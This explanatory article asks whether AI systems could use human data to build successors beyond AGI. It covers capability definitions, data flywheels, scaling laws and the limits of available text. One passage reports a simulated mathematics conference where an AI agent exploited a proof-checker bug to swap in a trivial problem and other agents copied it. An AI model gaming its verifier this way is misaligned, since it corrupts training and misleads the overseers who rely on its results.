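# Artificial hyper-intelligence: could AI systems use human data to build successors beyond AGI?

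## What is artificial hyper-intelligence, and what would it mean to build it from human data?

Artificial hyper-intelligence is a loose name for AI far beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches a typical person across a very broad set of cognitive tasks. The name is not an established technical term, and researchers mostly say "superintelligence" or "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) instead. None of them appears to define artificial hyper-intelligence as a separate stage.

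Human data is the text, demonstrations, judgements and records of behaviour that people produce. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of it, and people produce more whenever they use those models, by making requests, correcting answers and choosing which outputs to keep. The idea is that developers, or AI systems themselves, could use this data to build a more capable successor, then use that successor to build another, and continue until the systems surpass human ability.

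The closest thing to a dictionary definition of the term is IEEE's *Hyper-intelligence*, an unsigned topic page from the engineers' professional association. It treats the word as a near-synonym for superintelligence and requires a system to exceed the collective output of the best-informed human institutions. A companion page, IEEE's *Hyper-intelligent systems*, requires only "a capability level beyond human parity". A system slightly better than most professionals would meet the looser definition but fall far short of the stricter one. It is safest to read the word as "superintelligence" and then ask what level of capability the speaker means.

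### From the ultraintelligent machine to hyperintelligence

By the early 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good had outlined the idea, including the use of human data. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with a somewhat brain-like structure, which people would train roughly as they raise a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. Engineers would start with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably reach a baby's at many times the expense, and the baby Newton's for a little more money. They would then educate the machine, explain to it how it worked, and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The demonstrations, reinforcement and conversation used to train the machine would all count as human data today.

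He also described how it might fail. Machines might turn out to have modest intelligence and an immense memory. They would then translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired beside that of gifted people. People often make a similar complaint about language models today. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence would not be limited in this way, but he gave no argument for this.

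Good published the better-known statement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call that loop recursive self-improvement. The argument depends on the machine's ability to design, not on where its knowledge comes from, and it omits the schooling in the 1962 essay.

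Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes that condition, but History of Information's quotation leaves it out. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge repeated this forecast in *Technological Singularity*, where he preferred the phrase "superhuman intelligence".

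The AI writer J. Storrs Hall proposed a finer scale in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, using Greek prefixes to name levels of AI. Hypohuman AI is below the human range. Diahuman AI is crossing that range, already above it in some abilities, such as chess, and still below it in others. Epihuman AI is just above the range. To picture it, Hall suggests taking the ten smartest people you know, removing their egos, copying each a hundred times and having the resulting thousand work on one project. Hyperhuman AI is a thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated, which he thinks could outperform the whole human scientific community at any given task. He chose "hyper" because English speakers use it for a greater excess than "super", as in hypersonic flight, which begins at Mach 5, while supersonic flight begins at Mach 1. No one seems to have come closer to making "hyper" a separate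 level.

"Superintelligence" still became the prevailing term, and the usual reference point is philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 analysis. A widely cited definition, repeated by IEEE, requires a system to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Scientific American lists several forms that Bostrom considers. One is a difference in quality, like that between Einstein and someone with an intellectual disability. Another is collective, a team of Einsteins, and a third is speed, a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour. A system could be superintelligent through speed or numbers while using only concepts from human data, but superior quality seems to require more.

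James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, brought "hyperintelligence" to a general readership with his 2019 book *Novacene*. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) predicts beings that will design and build themselves from the AI systems people have already made, and will soon become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than their makers. He doesn't say how to measure those multiples, and his comparisons are mostly about reaction speed. He calls these beings "our offspring" and describes them as descendants of existing AI, but his account doesn't help determine whether a particular system is hyperintelligent.

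### How high is the bar?

Even AGI is hard to define. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that some experts place it decades away while others argue that it has already arrived. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models already outperform people in many respects and lack only generality.

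Genewein and colleagues count a system as artificial superintelligence (ASI) only if it outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains. This rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for the game of Go and for protein structure, because each is superhuman in a single domain. To illustrate the standard, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat this group, perhaps in a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to 2010 because a group with unlimited time and tools could first build an ASI and then give it the problem. They also consider a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. They reject this test, partly because it makes it easy to forget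 that someone still has to want the outputs.

Other definitions are looser. *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus, defines ASI as intelligence that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all domains, which could mean the abilities of one person at a time. Under DeepMind's definitions, a system that performs at expert level in all domains, but no higher, would fall between AGI and ASI.

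A rough calculation places ASI in DeepMind's sense between Hall's top two levels, epihuman and hyperhuman AI. DeepMind's threshold is tens of thousands of experts sped up tenfold, which is equal to at least a hundred thousand working at normal speed. Hall's epihuman AI is worth a thousand bright people and his hyperhuman AI a million. People's abilities don't add up this simply, but the comparison leaves some room for "hyper" to mean more than "super".

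At the top of the DeepMind scale sits Universal AI, a theoretical limit. It rests on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent and $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, meaning every world, with a rule for giving rewards, that a computer program could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. AIXI, a mathematical construction of Hutter's, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly. Real systems can only approach its score from below, which is why Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum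 and see no need to define AGI and ASI by very sharp boundaries.

They remark that AIXI is a procedure for learning, so comparing it with a finished language model is unfair unless AIXI has had the same training data. For the question of human data, this matters more than the formula does. A system's performance depends on both how well it learns and what people gave it to learn from, so an excellent learner with no human data could do worse, for a good while, than a mediocre one trained on a vast amount of it.

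### How developers make a model, and where the data come in

The library arrives mostly in pretraining, the first and broadest stage. Developers take a large neural network and a very large body of text and have the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For each token $x_t$ the network pays a penalty of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability it had assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the average penalty down. Predicting the next line of a proof or a quarrel takes some grasp of proofs and quarrels, and this is the usual explanation of how so plain an objective yields such broad abilities. The material is overwhelmingly human data,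 though less purely so every year, because people now publish a great deal of text that models wrote.

A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce similar responses. People write some of these examples, and other models generate the rest, which are called synthetic data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers also ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the original model further.

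The steering is usually done by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier can be a person or a model trained on people's ratings, but for mathematics and programming it can also be a proof checker or a suite of software tests. In that case people supply only the task and the check. Their contribution can shrink further, as with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

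Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to match and overtake it in computing power. These stages often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and highly curated data. Laboratories rarely publish their exact mix, but if this description is right, pretraining on human-written text no longer uses most of the computing power in at least some training runs. The later stages still start from the model that pretraining produces.

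Then the developer deploys the model, usually with its parameters frozen. A frozen model can use what a person tells it within a conversation, look things up and run tools, but none of this changes its parameters. The interaction data from these conversations, such as prompts, corrections, ratings and accepted or rejected outputs, affects a successor only if the developer keeps it, filters it and trains on it.

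Interaction data is partly synthetic, because in a conversation the person writes the questions and the model writes the replies. Genewein and colleagues see particular promise in this combination. They suggest that with millions or billions of users, and extra computing power spent on improving the replies, developers might gather training material "just beyond the frontier" of what the base model can do unaided. Synthetic data also derives indirectly from human data whenever the model that wrote it learned from people. Whether to count it as human data is partly a matter of definition, but the choice can determine whether building hyper-intelligence from human data seems possible.

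### Three questions in one

Whether AI could build hyper-intelligent successors from human data is really three questions, and answering yes to one tells us little about the others. Developers could use human data in every model they ever make and still hit Good's ceiling. A system could also pass human level by a method that used human data only as a starting point.

Developers plainly use human data to pretrain successors to their AI systems. It is less clear how much interaction data adds, and how much of this work AI systems do themselves. Genewein and colleagues separate improvements to an AI system's code and design from improvements through data that a system produces and others can reuse, such as a proof, a software tool or a long chain of reasoning. Developers can then train the next generation on that data. An AI system that selects, corrects and extends what people have written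 is building a successor from human data, while one that speeds up the training software is also building a successor, but hardly from human data.

A model that learns to predict people from human data might only become very good at imitating them. It might also combine what millions of people know, which could take it beyond any one of them. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether current models can get beyond the concepts they inherit or could be superhuman only in speed and memory.

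*Is human data still needed beyond that level?* A strong system may have nothing left to learn from material that helped a weak one. Hall expected advanced AI to obtain or deduce whatever knowledge it needed. An editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay suggested the opposite in a note, saying that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor had psychical research in mind, which is a weak example, but the same could be true of anything people know and never write down.

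## How is a data flywheel supposed to turn use into capability?

A data flywheel is a loop in which a developer trains a model on its users' interaction data, the better model attracts more use, and that use produces more data. In *Is knowledge power?*, an article on the economics of digital products, Hagiu and Wright call this data-enabled learning. They point out that companies ran a slow version long before AI, using surveys and focus groups whose lessons took months or years to reach the product.

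A start-up founder applied the argument to language models in the spring of 2024. In *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, Van Hautte (2024) reasoned that the leading developers had already used most of the suitable public text, so they would turn next to people's conversations with the models. He expected companies that own chat and messaging apps to pull ahead within the year. He also conceded that no company had yet exploited the loop effectively, and that the improvements to GPT-4 since its release felt iterative. His main evidence was Google's lead in web search, where economists have tested the idea directly.

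### Once around the loop

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to repair a function that crashes when a list is empty. The model proposes a change, the programmer rewrites one line of it, and the tests pass. That exchange makes a later model more capable only if several conditions are met.

The model has to be able to learn something from the request. If it could already repair the function perfectly, the exchange adds almost nothing. Much of what people ask also adds little because it resembles earlier requests. If the problem is far too hard, the programmer gives up, and the record contains a failure but no information about how to fix it.

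The data also has to be the right kind. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Google, with all its mail, calendar and search data, looked like an overwhelming competitor. The founder of x.ai, Dennis Mortensen, replied that Google had no relevant data at all, because none of it showed how a person responds to an agent's proposal. The only way to get that data is to run the agent and see what people write back. This is the best reason to think that interaction data could add something that a library of human text lacks.

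The model's developer must then log the exchange. Users may refuse permission, and the law may limit what a company can keep. Even a complete log usually ends when the conversation does. If the repaired function fails a month later, the developer will probably never find out.

Extracting a signal means deciding what the record implies about the answer. The programmer's rewritten line is a good signal because it is recorded alongside the line it replaced. A thumbs-up is weaker, since people sometimes accept a wrong answer that looks right or reject a correct one they didn't want to hear. This problem probably grows as models improve, because once a model knows more than its user, the user's approval is mostly evidence of how convincing the answer was.

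When filtering, the developer removes spam, duplicates, private details and, ideally, mistakes. To find the mistakes, the developer needs a verifier, and any mistakes it misses go into the training set as good examples. Using the current model as the verifier is inexpensive, but it will tend to pass errors it would have made itself.

For use to make a model more capable, training on one person's data has to improve the model for other people too. Hagiu and Wright separate across-user learning, in which one customer's data improves the product for others, from within-user learning, in which it improves the product only for that customer. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, draws them as separate loops. Across-user learning brings in more customers, while within-user learning leads the same customer to use the product more. An assistant that remembers a programmer's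 taste in variable names is more useful to her but no more capable. Van Hautte's fallback argument was that past conversations would let a model tailor itself to each person even if the general gains were modest. Such tailoring may be good business, but it doesn't lead towards superintelligence.

A store of past solutions could also form its own loop without retraining, because a frozen model can still look things up. Genewein and colleagues include this possibility in their account of self-improvement.

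The developer then has to release the new model at a price and speed that people will accept. A release also makes some of the old data stale, because the logs record how people responded to the previous model, including to mistakes the new one no longer makes. Hagiu and Wright argue that a company gets no lasting advantage from data that loses its relevance faster than the company learns from new data.

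Finally, people have to notice the improvement and care about it. Hagiu and Wright give the smart television as a counterexample. It can collect a lot of data on what its owner watches, but buyers choose a set mainly for its picture and size, so better recommendations sell few televisions and bring in little new data.

### DeepMind's version for the road to ASI

In the loop that Genewein and colleagues describe, more of the improvement comes from computation than from users' judgments. A model usually answers better if it can reason at length, or produce many candidate answers and keep the best. The developer then trains the next model to give the improved answers straight away, so that model starts from a higher level when it gets extra computation. AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search through possible continuations found better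 ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves immediately.

Millions or billions of users would supply an enormous variety of real problems, and the developer already has to pay for the computation to answer them. Genewein and colleagues see strong economic pressure to get more out of that spending. The computation could yield material just beyond the model's unaided ability, which should be especially useful for training because it is new to the model but still close to what it can do.

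If a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of twenty, fifty independent attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time. The developer gets a training example only if something can pick out a correct answer from the fifty, most of which will be wrong. With a reliable verifier, even a model that succeeds 5% of the time can supply correct solutions for training.

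AlphaZero had a perfect verifier because the rules of a game determine who has won, but most conversations have no equivalent. Genewein and colleagues call this general difficulty the evaluation problem and warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate if feedback can't keep pace with the systems. They describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. Training the next model on every proof that passed the checker would have taught it to cheat.

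Genewein and colleagues say only that the effect of users' interactions "may be significant". They don't estimate its size, so their claim describes a plausible mechanism but is not yet a forecast.

### When would the loop run away?

Whether a flywheel accelerates depends on its loop gain, which is the fraction of an initial increase that returns after one trip around the loop. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 1% more data brings 0.2% more quality, 1% more quality brings 2% more use, and data grows in proportion to use. The gain is

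$$g = 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4.$$

Now give the developer 10% more data from some outside source. Quality rises by 2%, use by 4%, and the loop returns 4% more data. The next round returns 1.6%, the one after that 0.64%, and the total approaches

$$10\% \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{10\%}{1 - 0.4} \approx 17\%.$$

The loop has turned 10% into 17% and then stopped. If the gain were exactly 1, every round would add another 10%. At 1.2, the rounds would add 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% and so on. Runaway growth, in which each round adds more than the last, requires a gain above 1.

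Progress can continue when the gain is below 1. A model with a constant number of users still yields new conversations every month, and its developer can keep learning from them. The loop also amplifies improvements from elsewhere, such as a better training method, but it won't speed up by itself.

With the same 0.2 for the effect of data on quality, the gain exceeds 1 only if each 1% improvement in quality increases use by more than 5%. This could happen for a while when a product crosses a threshold. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems. Going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy may take far more driving data than reaching 90%, but it is worth far more to customers because the remaining errors can kill people. A general assistant might cross similar thresholds when it becomes reliable enough to do a job unsupervised. Eventually, quality improvements must bring smaller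 increases in use, because the number of people and the time they can spend talking to a model are limited. Loops in which AI systems do the research themselves wouldn't face that limit.

### How fast the returns diminish

The 0.2 in the example stands for diminishing returns to data, and scaling laws give some idea of its real size. The best known comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models. It predicts $L$, a model's average penalty for its next-token predictions, from its number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

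$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the minimum loss, which neither a larger model nor more data can reduce. The term with $N$ is the loss added by having too small a model, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by having too little data. Halving the data term takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data, or about 12 times as much with the published exponent, $\beta = 0.28$.

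In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found that the published formula fitted its own data badly. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. Their exponent is 0.3658, which lowers the multiple to about 6.7 (6.5 if the exponent is rounded to 0.37). The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The team had also rounded its exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

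In the re-fitted formula, the data term is about 0.20 for a hundred billion tokens, 0.085 for a trillion, and 0.037 for ten trillion. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as many new tokens as the first and removes less than half as much error. The floor, 1.82, is much larger than any of these values.

The exponent varies with the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) used 117 training runs on programming code and reports an exponent of 0.2983. In *Skaling* (2026), a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to two further sets of runs, their own and a published set called Farseer.

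| Fit of the Chinchilla formula | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 6.7 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.2983 | 10 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.31 | 9 times |

The formula itself is now in some doubt. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that it describes the runs behind a fit well but predicts larger runs worse and worse as the gap in computing power grows. Videau and colleagues blame its assumption that model size and data act independently, and they add one exponent, $k$, to connect them:

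$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

Setting $k = 1$ recovers the Chinchilla law, but their main fits put $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45. On three large runs they had held out of their own set, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the largest Farseer runs it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla measurements the new law does about as well as the old one. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested formulas of this connected kind on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and found them particularly good for models with unusually little or unusually much data for their size. The new law is a promising successor to Chinchilla, but it is not yet settled that it should replace it.

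If Videau and colleagues are right, extra data helps a larger model more, so returns will fall sooner for a developer who keeps collecting conversations without enlarging the model. Their law also makes "halving the data term" a less meaningful target. For a very large model, the error above the floor shrinks in proportion to $D^{-k\beta}$, where $k\beta$ is about 0.16 and 0.20 in the full-set fits. Halving that error would take roughly 75 or 35 times the data. These multiples are much larger than 12, but the fitted floor is also lower, which leaves more error above it to remove. On the Farseer runs, the floor drops from 0.45 to almost zero. Videau and colleagues warn against reading that literally, because none of their runs is large enough to separate a real floor from a slowly shrinking error. The returns clearly diminish, but nobody has yet shown where they end.

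Adding 1% to the data cuts the data term by about $\beta$%. With the re-fitted exponent $\beta$ of 0.3658, the loop's gain exceeds 1 only if each 1% cut in that term brings more than 2.7% more use. This assumes that all the training data comes from users. If conversations made up only 5% of the tokens, 1% more conversations would add just 0.05% to the data, and each 1% cut would have to bring about 55% more use. Under these assumptions, runaway growth looks very unlikely.

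The strongest objection to this calculation is that it counts all tokens equally. A correction that targets a known weakness may be worth many tokens of ordinary web text, and loss is a poor measure of whether a model can do someone's job. Researchers are starting to replace raw token counts. *InfoLaw* (2026) weights data by quality and repetition, and finds that traditional scaling laws predict too much improvement at high computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that Chinchilla assumes every token is new to the model, but repeated text brings diminishing returns. High quality could therefore make user data more valuable than its share of tokens suggests, although users repeat one another a lot, which would reduce that value.

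### What economists have found

Economists mostly study whether data protects a company from its rivals, which is a different question from whether it makes a product more capable. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright tell executives that they are usually wrong to expect an unbeatable lead from customer data. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences so quickly that Nest, the pioneer, soon faced serious competitors. Rivals can often copy visible improvements without the data behind them. They can also buy substitute data, as makers of spam filters do, or win with a better algorithm.

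Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, build several of these considerations into a formal model. In it, a company's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data it has accumulated and what customers believe. They add that data network effects are usually weaker than standard network effects, like those of a telephone system, where every new subscriber directly makes the service more useful to the others.

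Flattening returns and ageing data matter more for hyper-intelligence than copying by rivals, because they limit what anyone can build. When rivals copy an improvement, the first company loses its edge but the capability spreads. A very strong flywheel might also slow progress. Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller modelled markets in which user data makes innovation cheaper, and found that one company tends to take over. Its rivals then stop investing, and the leader has less reason to innovate.

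*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that predictive performance has diminishing returns to data. Basic statistics supports this. If a search engine estimates from $n$ past clicks what share of people prefer a page, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes four times as many clicks to cut the error in half and sixteen times as many to cut it to a quarter. The argument also suited Google, since regulators have less reason to intervene if its lead comes from a better algorithm rather than from data that nobody else can get.

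Several studies support the general pattern. Di He and colleagues compared logs of several hundred billion searches on two large engines. The share of people who clicked the top result rose with the number of past searches for the same query, but by less and less. Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that longer histories made Amazon's predictions more accurate, also with diminishing returns. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found that more data improved Yahoo's search results, and that personal information about users sped up the learning. But these studies are observational, and a popular query may simply be easier to answer than a rare one. Di He and colleagues said the ideal experiment would hold the difficulty fixed and vary only the data.

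Klein and colleagues ran that experiment in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. They sorted a week of German queries into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz kept its algorithm and web index fixed and produced results using 12 different amounts of past-click data, from 0.1% to 100%. To simulate having 10%, it divided every click count by ten and rounded down, so a page with ten clicks kept one and a page with nine kept none. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from. They rated results from five of the data levels and from Google and Bing.

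For popular queries, quality rose until Cliqz was using about 20% of its data and then hardly changed. With all its data, Cliqz roughly matched Google on these queries. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's, but they were still improving when the data ran out. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they accounted for 74% of the traffic.

The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts, and because scaling down the counts leaves out the extra noise of a small sample. It also doesn't show whether Cliqz could have matched Google on rare queries with enough data. In a trial in China that let the algorithm adjust, Lei, Chen and Sen cut off a smaller search engine's access to data from the market leader, and the share of users who clicked the smaller engine's search suggestions fell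 by 4.6%.

Van Hautte's analogy with Google is therefore partly right. User data improves search, and a company with little of it is at a real disadvantage. But clicks help a search engine choose among pages that people have already written, which is very different from learning to write a better page than any of them.

The difference between popular and rare queries may matter more for AI than the overall effect. Problems at the edge of a model's ability are presumably rare too, at least in the specific form each person meets. If they behave like rare searches, more data about them would keep helping long after more data about common requests had stopped. But each problem comes up so seldom that a developer would need an enormous number of users to collect much data about it.

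## How much human data is left, and how much do conversations with AI add?

The "data wall" is the point at which developers have trained on all the suitable published text and cannot get more as fast as they want it. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best dataset size grows with the square root of computing power, so it should roughly double every year. The public web grows far more slowly, probably by less than 10% a year. If demand keeps doubling, it will overtake the supply, however large the supply is now.

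Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the phrase "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites both but disagrees, noting that developers built almost all of today's models on data from the public web, which is only part of what people write. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a data shortage would stall the scaling of AI.

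### Counting the public text

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by Epoch AI. They first estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, looked up how many pages Google reported for each, and compared the results with how often the words occur in a large sample of web text. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, so the central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After combining the uncertainties, they got a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Google's page counts are one source of the uncertainty, because its ordinary results page shows counts about half as large as those from its programming interface.

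Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from earlier filtering experiments that a developer could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, though with diminishing returns, so they assumed that repetition could multiply its value by five at most. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the result is about 306 trillion. Their own estimate is 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

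To find out when a single training run would use all of it, they projected the size of datasets in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extends the historical trend, which is growth of about 2.4 times a year from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from forecasts of computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of $C$ operations should use

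$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. For $C = 5 \times 10^{28}$ this is about 400 trillion, close to the whole effective stock. They expected training runs to reach that level in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

Developers could use up the available human data sooner by "overtraining", or training a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues projected full use by 2027 if developers trained on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At a hundred times the recommended number, full use would have come in 2025.

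In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. The later estimate is about 30 times as large because researchers had learnt that carefully filtered web pages can beat books and scientific papers as training material, and that repeating data does little harm at first. The size of the stock therefore depends on technique as well as on how much people write, and a better filter could move the date again. No newer estimate seems to have replaced the group's, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still relies on the group's work to describe the limit on training data.

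### What developers have used so far

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are well below 300 trillion tokens, and they have stopped growing. Tramel, who keeps a tracker of synthetic pretraining, quotes the Qwen3 report's figure of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Epoch AI's table of training sets goes up to August 2025. For 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. Xiaomi's model card for *MiMo V2.5 Pro* gives 27 trillion, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.

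| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI, Tramel |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | SemiAnalysis |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2026 | 27 | Model card |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 | *DeepSeek-V4* |

At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would have become about 100 trillion by the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's table has one far larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That entry has no explanation, and the table lists 23 trillion for a smaller sister model released the same day, so the larger figure is best left out of the comparison.

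The plateau may mean that good text is getting scarce, or that developers prefer to filter harder or use more of their computing power on the later stages of training. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but was trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens, less than half as many as Qwen3. The plateau may also mean that the largest datasets are secret. Villalobos and colleagues already had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend because the developers had not disclosed the size of the training sets.

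The plateau looks more like a hard limit when compared with the amount of text available without repetition. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes the gain from training on the same text more than once. Without that gain, 10% to 40% of the indexed web is 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens. Qwen3's training set would equal 18% to 71% of that if it were all distinct human text from the web. It is unlikely to be, so the true share is probably lower, but a developer who wants ten times as much good, new, public text may not be able to find it.

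In the Chinchilla formula as Epoch AI refitted it, going from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would cut the data term, the part of the predicted loss due to limited training data, from about 0.023 to 0.011. These datasets are much larger than those used for the fit, but the formula gives no reason to expect that the remaining public text would by itself take a model far beyond its present ability.

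Progress would continue even after the text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model while keeping the dataset fixed could deliver as much progress as a further hundredfold increase in computing power normally would, before the gains level off. Better methods also get more from the same text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes work from 2025 in which training repeatedly on the same text eventually led models to overfit, or learn the peculiarities of that text. The researchers made much better use of the data by strengthening safeguards against overfitting and combining several models, and they could distil the gains into much smaller models.

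The web's images are equivalent to perhaps 300 trillion tokens and its videos to perhaps 1,350 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues considered too little to prevent a shortage. They were more hopeful about synthetic data and about transferring what models learn from other fields, such as genomics. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past the shortage "relatively smoothly" with data that AI agents generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

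### Text that people keep private

People write far more than they publish on open web pages. To check their first count, Villalobos and colleagues used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the years, they got about 3,100 trillion tokens, including social media posts that search engines can't reach.

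Private messages are another large source. In 2020, the apps now owned by Meta carried 100 billion messages a day. The average length in a sample of six million WhatsApp messages was 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues converted this to 4.5 tokens, which gives about 165 trillion tokens a year. The conversion seems to be backwards, because elsewhere they take a token to be about 0.8 words. At that rate, 5.66 words would be about seven tokens, and the yearly total would be nearer 260 trillion.

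The correction makes little difference to their conclusion, because when demand more than doubles every year, even a very large addition is soon used up. They calculate that adding closed platforms and messaging apps to the indexed web, for a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

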